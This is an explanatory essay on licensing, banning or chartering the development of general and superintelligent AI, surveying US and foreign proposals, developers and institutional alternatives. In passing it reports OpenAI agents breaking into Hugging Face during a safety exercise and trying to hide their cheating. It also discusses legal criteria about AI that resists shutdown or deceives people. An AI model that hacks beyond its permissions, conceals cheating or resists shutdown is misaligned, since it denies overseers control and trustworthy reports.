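# Who should be permitted to build general artificial intelligence, and what should be required of developers

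## What the question means and who builds frontier systems today

General artificial intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds them across most of it. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, are trying to build one or the other. Governments disagree about whether these companies should first need permission, as a bank does to take deposits, and what they should have to show to get it. In the United States, the question was still open in December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described many bills and drafts in Congress, some with backers in both parties, but no consensus on which ideas could survive into a final law.

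People in the field call these companies frontier developers: organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### Two terms without an agreed test

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also quoted him saying, more cautiously, that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that OpenAI did not formally make that claim in its launch materials.

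The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine intelligence, published Astra's results on its hardest test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the system must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Both scores beat the previous record. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", since success in closed puzzle worlds was never meant as proof of AGI.

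Brockman and Kamradt were partly talking about different things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", while ARC Prize means the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The case for AGI looks thin even by OpenAI's definition. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, though this doesn't settle the matter because a benchmark score doesn't measure the share of economically valuable work a system can do. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, thought that AGI had already arrived in March.

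If a law banned building AGI without a licence, the industry would have been in breach since the spring on Huang's view, but nobody would be in breach yet on Kamradt's. A judge would have no accepted test for choosing between them, which is one reason legislators tend to write rules around things they can measure, such as computing power or spending.

Superintelligence raises the same difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on it, described it in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. The bill that followed uses different criteria. As summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), they include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured computer systems without authorisation, and to keep operating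 when a person tries to shut the system down. These criteria describe dangerous abilities more than a degree of intelligence, and a system could meet some of them while remaining worse than people at many other tasks. OpenAI's agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision) had already broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a safety exercise in the summer of 2026.

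### What a frontier model takes to build

A developer first buys or rents thousands of specialised chips and links them into a cluster, often in a data centre owned by Microsoft, Google or Amazon. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. A cluster of that size draws as much electricity as a town, so the developer has to find and pay for a power supply as well as the chips.

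The next step is training. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the model begins as a structure of random numbers with no abilities. Software feeds it huge quantities of text and other data, usually has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. Further rounds of training make the model more useful and may make it better behaved. Few people know how to do this well at the largest scale. Smith found that this expertise was mostly in industry and universities and lacking in the federal government, which complicates any plan to have officials judge developers.

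Training a model produces a very large file containing its weights, the numbers it learned. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips. Producing the file may take months and a great deal of money, but copying it costs almost nothing. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may then download and modify these open-weight models. Others lose control of their weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for them, and how users posted the file on several websites within a week.

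This affects when developers should have to get permission. An inspector can find a building with 100,000 chips in it, but once a model's weights are on the internet, nobody can recall them. A thief can also take the weights before the developer releases them, and a rule that applies only at release would then come too late.

### Who the developers are

Seven developers account for most of the models that come up in comparisons at the frontier in late 2026.

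| Developer | Models | Country | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | United States | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation |
| Anthropic | Claude | United States | Public benefit corporation |
| Google | Gemini | United States | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta | Muse | United States | Listed company |
| xAI | Grok | United States | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit corporation |
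| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China | Private company that grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | China | Company funded by venture capital |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. None of the seven is a government body or a university.

Which developers belong on the list is a matter of judgement. The UK's data protection regulator recently examined ten of the world's largest developers of general-purpose models, and TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) names them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, as well as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cohere and Stability AI. Neither xAI nor Moonshot AI was among them. The regulator was concerned with personal data, so its selection doesn't rank developers by capability, but a licensing authority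 would also have to decide which of these companies to include.

### From a promise to a ban

Governments have a range of controls, the weakest of which is a voluntary promise. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company that withdraws from it breaks no law. Registration is slightly stricter, requiring the developer to tell the government who it is and what it is doing. Under disclosure rules, the developer must also hand over or publish information such as its safety rules, test results and accidents. In an audit, an outsider checks whether that information is true and whether it meets a standard.

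Under all of these, the developer may proceed unless somebody stops it. Under model approval, the developer must instead get permission before it trains, uses or releases a particular model. A developer licence applies the same rule to the organisation, which may not do the work at all until it has permission. Under a ban, permission is not available.

The order is only rough, since it is based on who has to wait for whom and is a poor guide to how demanding the conditions are. A licence granted to anyone who fills in a form would restrain a developer less than a yearly audit by inspectors who know the technology and can impose fines.

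People often confuse licensing a developer with approving a model. A driving licence permits a person to drive, while type approval permits a manufacturer to sell a particular model of car. Similarly, an AI developer's licence would depend on the organisation's security, staff and record of honesty, and approval of a model would depend on that model's test results. A government may well want both, because a careful company can still produce a dangerous model, and a company that fails to protect its model weights can produce one that passes every test.

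Smith uses the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI to show how several licences might apply to one model. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it to customers. He also describes a lighter version with a single licence at release, conditional on how the developer had trained the model.

### Licensing proposals, 2023 to 2024

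Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to wide attention on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to take the licence away. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared two months later, with 24 authors who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It compared AI with aviation, banking and drug manufacture, where a company needs permission before it acts. The paper argued that requiring permission at release might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model earlier and developers use models internally long before customers see them. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, since it happened during an exercise rather than in customer use. But the paper held that licensing was warranted only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other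 approaches looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could have been excessive. It also warned that regulation can entrench the leading companies, and that a regulator without enough expertise may end up serving the industry it oversees.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that called for a licensing regime for advanced models, but Congress did not enact it. California's legislature then passed a milder bill with no licensing requirement, Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous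 in the wrong setting.

### Since the veto

California passed a narrower law in 2025, based on disclosure and incident reports. The federal executive branch kept to voluntary arrangements. By July 2026 it was close to a final framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

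Several of the leading proposals in Congress would let developers start work freely but give the government power to intervene. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Senate negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would make it much harder for the government to intervene. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and could do so only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. All of these proposals require the government to show danger, whereas a licence would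 require the developer to show competence.

*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) sets out the clearest attempt to revive licensing. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business, modelled on the charters of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, that charters would need reapproval every ten years, and that high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The plan therefore combines a developer licence with model approval. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

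No major jurisdiction appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission and manage serious risks, but not to get permission before training. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports for frontier companies, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists no licence among these duties, and the government has not yet published a draft law. Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that British ministers have proposed broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their products.

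China comes closest to a permission system, though its existing and proposed controls apply to public services and exports rather than domestic training. Since 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of some technologies and requiring export licences for others, with AI prominent among them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to begin registering immediately, before the rules were final.

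## Whether anyone should be permitted to build it

Requiring licences, charters or audits assumes that a government will let somebody build these systems. Some politicians and researchers would let nobody build superintelligence for now. Others would allow it for developers who meet set conditions, and a few would let anyone try. The three positions overlap more than they appear to in speeches. The main proposals for a ban include a licensing scheme for weaker systems, and President Trump, who opposes slowing American companies down, also wants to keep China behind them.

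### Nobody, for now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do the work safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must hold, the public could refuse even if scientists were satisfied. The statement leaves open how to establish either condition, for instance whether buy-in means a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature.

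Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, has worked out what a prohibition might involve. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues for stopping before a dangerous system exists, because a developer that has spent a fortune on one will be under enormous pressure to use it, and because it could be stolen.

His plan depends on capping computation. Developers could not use more than 10^27 operations to produce a model or run one faster than 10^20 operations a second, and they would have to report anything above 10^25 operations. If a chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice, a cluster of 100,000 chips, the number OpenAI used for Astra, would reach the cap in just under four months. The cap would therefore take effect at roughly the scale of today's largest training runs.

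Aguirre concedes that a cap on computation is imprecise, because computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A cap that allows today's AI might also allow an AGI that could disrupt society. He would therefore add strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took care, for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. A company could avoid this liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but not general. He expects most companies to give up on full AGI if their own leaders bear the risk. But liability works only if there is a solvent company left to sue, and he accepts that it is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters. He would then require licences, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. He does not rule out people one day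 choosing to build an AGI they can control.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban would be permanent and cover both building and deploying superintelligence. The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the level at which Aguirre asks only for reports. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

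Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. For AI below the level of superintelligence, the bill would therefore impose a pause followed by licensing. Because the pause ends with an event rather than on a set date, a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty.

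A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that would force the company to dissolve and stop doing business for good.

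The definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The first version appears in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar. The second appears in their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

| | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
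| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The earlier wording would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, because it would cover any system that equalled people across a broad range of tasks. If AGI has already arrived, as Jensen Huang says, the wording would ban products now on sale. The sponsors may not have intended this. On the same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

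The later wording does not ban a system that equals people without exceeding them, or one that exceeds them in many fields but not in most. Such a system would still come under the pause and then need approval if it took 10^25 operations to train. Neither version specifies which people the system is compared with. Beating an average adult at most tasks is far easier than beating the best specialist in each, and a court might find that some current models already meet the easier test.

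A system that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion could meet the alternative test even if it was poor at everything else. The summary's word "undermining", which the release omits, might even have covered a system that could run an effective disinformation campaign.

Stan's account of the bill's text and the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, both give the "exceeds" version. Crowell & Moring's criteria, such as resisting shutdown, may come from another part of the bill. Roll Call reports a separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. But Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign.

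Axios reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face break-in. A strict ban on systems that can deceive people might therefore prohibit models already in use, while a duty to watch for deception would not.

Crowell & Moring list Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, as a co-sponsor of the bill, which had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. It will lapse when that Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump remains president and could veto it. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, wants to go further and also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. In September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. No government has yet enacted such a ban.

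### Only developers who meet conditions

The usual argument for conditional permission compares AI with aviation, banking and medicines. Casar himself made this comparison when he said that letting AI companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". A conditional scheme also doesn't require the government to define superintelligence. Officials can ask narrower questions, such as whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen and whether its safeguards survive a determined attack. Useful systems can go on sale in the meantime.

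Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, have since put forward a bill of this kind. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the bill would set up a federal testing programme and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would include classified tests, third-party assessments, and attacks at least as strong as those real users attempt. Officials would also prepare for extreme cases, up to possible nationalisation.

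Some people who worry about superintelligence prefer this approach to a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

A conditional scheme depends on its tests, though. If no test can show that a superintelligent system is safe, a strict regulator will never grant permission, which makes the scheme a ban, while a lax one will grant it based on inadequate tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also takes effect at deployment, and a developer can lose control of a system before then. Aguirre's top licence tier would close that gap by requiring quantitative safety guarantees before development starts, but probably no developer could supply them today.

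### Anyone

Few people say outright that anyone should be free to build superintelligence. Arguments for that freedom are mostly objections to giving someone the power to issue permits. Whoever issues them decides who gets to own a very powerful technology, and can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. If many developers were free to compete, at least no single company or ministry would control the technology, and existing laws against hacking, fraud and violence would still apply to all of them.

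Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece on the Sanders plan, makes part of this case but accepts that the dangers are real. It cites the losses of the US Postal Service and Amtrak as reasons to doubt that Washington could oversee AI, then concedes that the comparison proves nothing about a regulator. Its more serious objection is that oversight could be politicised, because a cabinet department answers to the president. This objection applies more to charters than to a fixed cap on computation, which leaves officials little room for favouritism. An independent agency outside the cabinet, such as the one El-Sayed proposes, would partly address it. But the main weakness of leaving the field open is that punishing a developer afterwards cannot remedy irreversible damage.

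Trump comes closest to this position among people in power. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He has in mind freedom for American companies, since he also promised to keep the country's lead over China and everyone else.

### Consent to the risk

Sanders says that the American people and people throughout the world, not a handful of technology executives, must determine humanity's future. Aguirre likewise objects to a race between "tech moguls" that leaves most of humanity uninvolved. Their complaint can be set out as an argument. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to some risk of catastrophe, and nobody may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. People haven't agreed, so nobody may build it until they do.

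The size of the risk is a matter of opinion, because there is no record of superintelligent systems from which to calculate a probability. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said in support of the Sanders bill that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Trump calls the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". In the break-ins of 2026, developers lost control on a scale far short of catastrophe. Trump has no better evidence that the risk is zero than Scholz has that it is high, and the argument requires only that the risk be more than negligible.

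The second premise is too strong. Drivers, airlines and power stations put strangers at risk without asking each of them. Most people accept this because the risks are small, the benefits are widely shared and an elected legislature has set the rules. A better premise would be that a grave risk needs approval through a process that the people exposed to it can reasonably accept. Under that premise, the decision couldn't be left to the companies, but a legislature could license the work on conditions.

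Congress answers to Americans, but a catastrophe could kill people anywhere, and no existing body can consent on behalf of humanity. If consent required every country's agreement, one government could veto any technology with global effects. A ban would also make some people wait without their consent, such as patients whom a more advanced AI might have helped to cure.

### "Others will build it anyway"

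Opponents of a ban reply that American restraint would only change who builds general AI first. The Los Angeles Times describes the prospect that China would continue development as one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. Casar told reporters that people in the technology industry, among others, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

The argument treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival may be building for the same reason. In that case, each side builds because it expects the other to, and so helps make the other's expectation come true. Formal models of races examine this pattern in detail. An agreement could remove the reason to build if each side could check that the other was complying. Keep the Future Human holds that they could, because training at this scale takes specialised chips that only a handful of companies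 can supply. Chips can have built-in controls that report their location or limit which other chips they connect to. Aguirre grants that no party can easily stop alone, and his plan depends on China and the United States each deciding for its own reasons not to build superintelligence.

Trump's own claim that the United States leads China "by a lot" in the AI race weakens the case for hurry. If he is right, the United States could slow down for some time without losing first place, and use that time to negotiate. Slowing down would be riskier if he is wrong and the lead is small.

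Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control, in which Ronald Reagan reached a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their hostility. The comparison shows that rivals can agree on limits, but not that they can agree to forgo a weapon neither has yet, because the 1987 treaty eliminated missiles that both sides had already built and that inspectors could count. Inspectors would find software harder to count than missiles, but data centres would be no harder.

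Although nothing here makes superintelligence inevitable, the China argument does show that a country that stops alone may achieve only a limited delay. This is a real difficulty for the Sanders bill, which would start a pause at home immediately but make international agreements only a policy aim.

### A cautious developer at the front

Anthropic and its supporters argue that if someone is going to build general artificial intelligence, a careful company should be among the leaders, where it can study the most capable models, set an example and influence the rules. If it withdrew, they say, less careful companies would be left in the lead.

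This argument has the same weakness as the claim that someone will build the systems whatever happens. It also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals, that it will stay careful under commercial pressure, and that its presence doesn't make the others go faster. Sanders's office attacked the second assumption. It quoted earlier promises by OpenAI to "halt further development", by Meta to "stop development" and by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay new models if safety fell behind, and said none had taken "meaningful steps" to back them up. That is a sponsor's judgment, and people can disagree about how long a pause must be to count as meaningful, but a company can rewrite a promise it makes to itself.

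Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly conceded the last point in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He urged slower development across the industry and proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers and cooperation among governments. He would have had less need to ask for everyone's cooperation if a cautious leader could set the pace by example. Staff of the laboratories made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

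Pacing is not a ban. Amodei wants developers to approach the same destination more slowly, whereas Sanders wants to forbid them to arrive.

Trump answered on 14 September by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He was right to question their motives, though perhaps not for the reason he had in mind. An agreed pace would tend to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead, so the executives' calls are weak evidence of danger. Employees who back a ban on their own employer's work have less to gain. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the employees who signed were self-selected, so we can infer little from their support about what most of their colleagues think.

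### The cost of delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases and make people richer, slowing its development would delay those benefits. Casar tried to address this concern by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". How much the pause would delay such breakthroughs depends on which systems produce them. A specialised model for designing drugs may need far less than 10^25 operations. A general model that can run a research programme probably needs more, and the pause would delay its successors.

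A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose advanced AI would save *B* lives a year and a pause delays it by *d* years, so that the pause costs *B* × *d* lives. Suppose also that the pause lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by *r*. It then saves *r* × 8 billion lives on average, and is worth its price if

*r* > (*B* × *d*) / 8 billion.

If AI would save a million lives a year, a five-year pause has to cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million annual deaths, the pause would have to cut the risk by just under 4 points. The required cut would be smaller if we counted future generations and larger if we counted lost income.

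These thresholds apply to *r*, the amount by which the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe, which may be much smaller than the risk itself. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% therefore can't assume that a pause would meet them, even though they look low. If researchers used five years to learn how to control such systems, *r* could be large. If they learned little, or development moved to a country with weaker safeguards, *r* could be close to zero or even negative, and people would die because of the delay without any meaningful reduction in risk. The lives lost to delay are therefore a strong objection to a pause that achieves little, but a much weaker one to a pause that rivals join and researchers use well.

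### What voters have said

Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. CBS interviewed thousands of people at polling places and in the weeks before the election.

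The 56% measures how much the subject mattered to people. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence and someone who wanted to beat China to it could both have called AI a major factor. The wording also combines AI with data centres, so a voter worried only about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about extinction.

Other polls show which way opinion leans, though mostly on data centres. CBS found large majorities against having one built in their own community, and most voters thought that AI did more harm than good. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. It found that 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, with opposition at 52% among Republicans and 76% among Democrats. The researchers asked opponents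 to explain their reasons in their own words. Of the answers, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

According to the same article, voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. A national ban on data centres would slow AI development, but a voter can oppose a data centre nearby and still want American companies to build superintelligence somewhere else. The results also don't show whom the public would trust to decide. For a poll to guide Congress, pollsters would have to offer a ban, a licence and free development as separate choices, and ask whether the companies, a regulator, elected politicians or an international body should decide.

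## Which kind of organisation should do the work

A government that permits the work also has some say in who does it. Private companies build frontier systems today because they had the money and the engineers first, and no government chose them. Researchers and officials have suggested three alternatives: a single national project, a partnership of allied governments and companies, and an international body with a monopoly on the work. The same five questions apply to each: whether it can do the work, what would push it to cut corners, who could stop it, how well it could guard its model weights, and what its leaders could do with the result.

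### Competing companies

Companies already do this work, but they may not be able to keep paying for it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) extrapolated past growth and found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was possible by 2030. It would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Belfield thinks only a few technology giants and their partners could compete at that scale. His projection assumes that bigger training runs will keep producing better models. If they don't, there is much less reason to pool money.

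Competition pushes companies to hurry. They answer to investors and have limited cash, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. But a government can stop a private company if the law lets it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a national regulator that would license developers and could withdraw a licence, order a shutdown or delete a system.

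Companies are weakest at guarding their models' weights. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and the fifth should withstand the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third. The upper levels would require windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices, and vetting that covers an employee's finances and sex life. If only one company adopted these measures, it would lose staff to its rivals, and American law might not let it turn away foreign nationals unless the government required it to. A government could remove both obstacles by imposing the same rules on every developer, without taking over any of them.

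### An American "Manhattan Project"

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points to two calls in 2024 for a national AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to draw the leading laboratories into a joint project at a secure site. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted Congress to fund a race to AGI through long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Despite its model, the commission's plan looks more like defence procurement than a government laboratory.

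A fully state-run project would be hard to set up. Belfield points out that buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, while seizing them would provoke lawsuits and fierce political opposition. He also thinks the US government is no longer used to running large industrial projects itself. Still, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have officials prepare for nationalisation as a last resort.

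The main attraction of a secret project run by one government is security, because a state can vet staff and guard buildings in ways that a company can't. But other countries would have reason to fear such a project, and they might race, steal the weights or threaten force. The original Manhattan Project also sets a poor example of oversight. According to Belfield, officials paid for much of it from an account that they concealed from the Cabinet, the vice-president and Congress.

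### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States share the work with companies and democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. For a pilot, the partners would agree on a site, commit money and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current generation. They would then build a cluster and train one frontier model, with risk assessments before, during and after training. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, every year or two.

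Private projects would join the partnership later. Companies could still legally train their own frontier models, but chip makers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and perhaps only to it. Companies outside the partnership could also train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. The final stage would be an agreement with rivals such as China, which could monitor the partnership without joining it.

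Users might reach the model through a central service, or the partnership might transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Belfield compares the second arrangement to a plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations under inspection. The comparison makes the plan look safer than it is, because licensees could copy the weights, which a power station can't do with its fuel.

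The US government would have good reasons to share the work with allies. The machines that make advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML, most of the chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, and allies could help to pay. A rival might also worry less about a surprise attack, because an American president would find it hard to bring several governments and companies into a secret plan. But every extra partner gives spies another way in. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States and have American security services guard them.

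Belfield expects the United States to make the partnership's decisions. Allies could object or withdraw, but they would probably have no vote, since Washington would not accept a system in which they could outvote it. He recognises that withdrawal is a weak threat for countries that depend on American troops for their defence. The power to stop the project would therefore rest mostly with the White House, as it would in a national project. His model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay for different levels of access, and he admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

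### "CERN for AI" and MAGIC

CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded because none of them could afford the largest accelerators alone. "CERN for AI" now refers to several plans, including a shared laboratory for basic research, one for safety research, and one that trains frontier models. Belfield cites a report that the European Commission, inspired by CERN, was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years.

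CERN is a useful model for funding an AI laboratory, but not for handling secrecy. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas a laboratory that trained frontier models would have to keep its most valuable result, the weights, from nearly everyone. Belfield concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

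*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal. Its consortium, which TIME presented as one form a CERN for AI might take, would be the only body in the world permitted to train advanced models. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any other training run above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 operations. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, so the limit would have prohibited the training of a model that was already on sale.

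The consortium would first try to build systems about as capable as GPT-4 that researchers could prove safe. It would move on to stronger systems only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for safer designs, and that such designs would lose to ordinary ones in a free market. The plan therefore depends on the monopoly, since a faster and less careful rival would otherwise overtake the consortium.

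They would cut the facility off from the internet, monitor its scientists' private lives and threaten leakers with prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that secrets can be kept. But the project hid the bomb better from the American public than from its main rival, the Soviet Union, which received the project's work from Klaus Fuchs and other spies.

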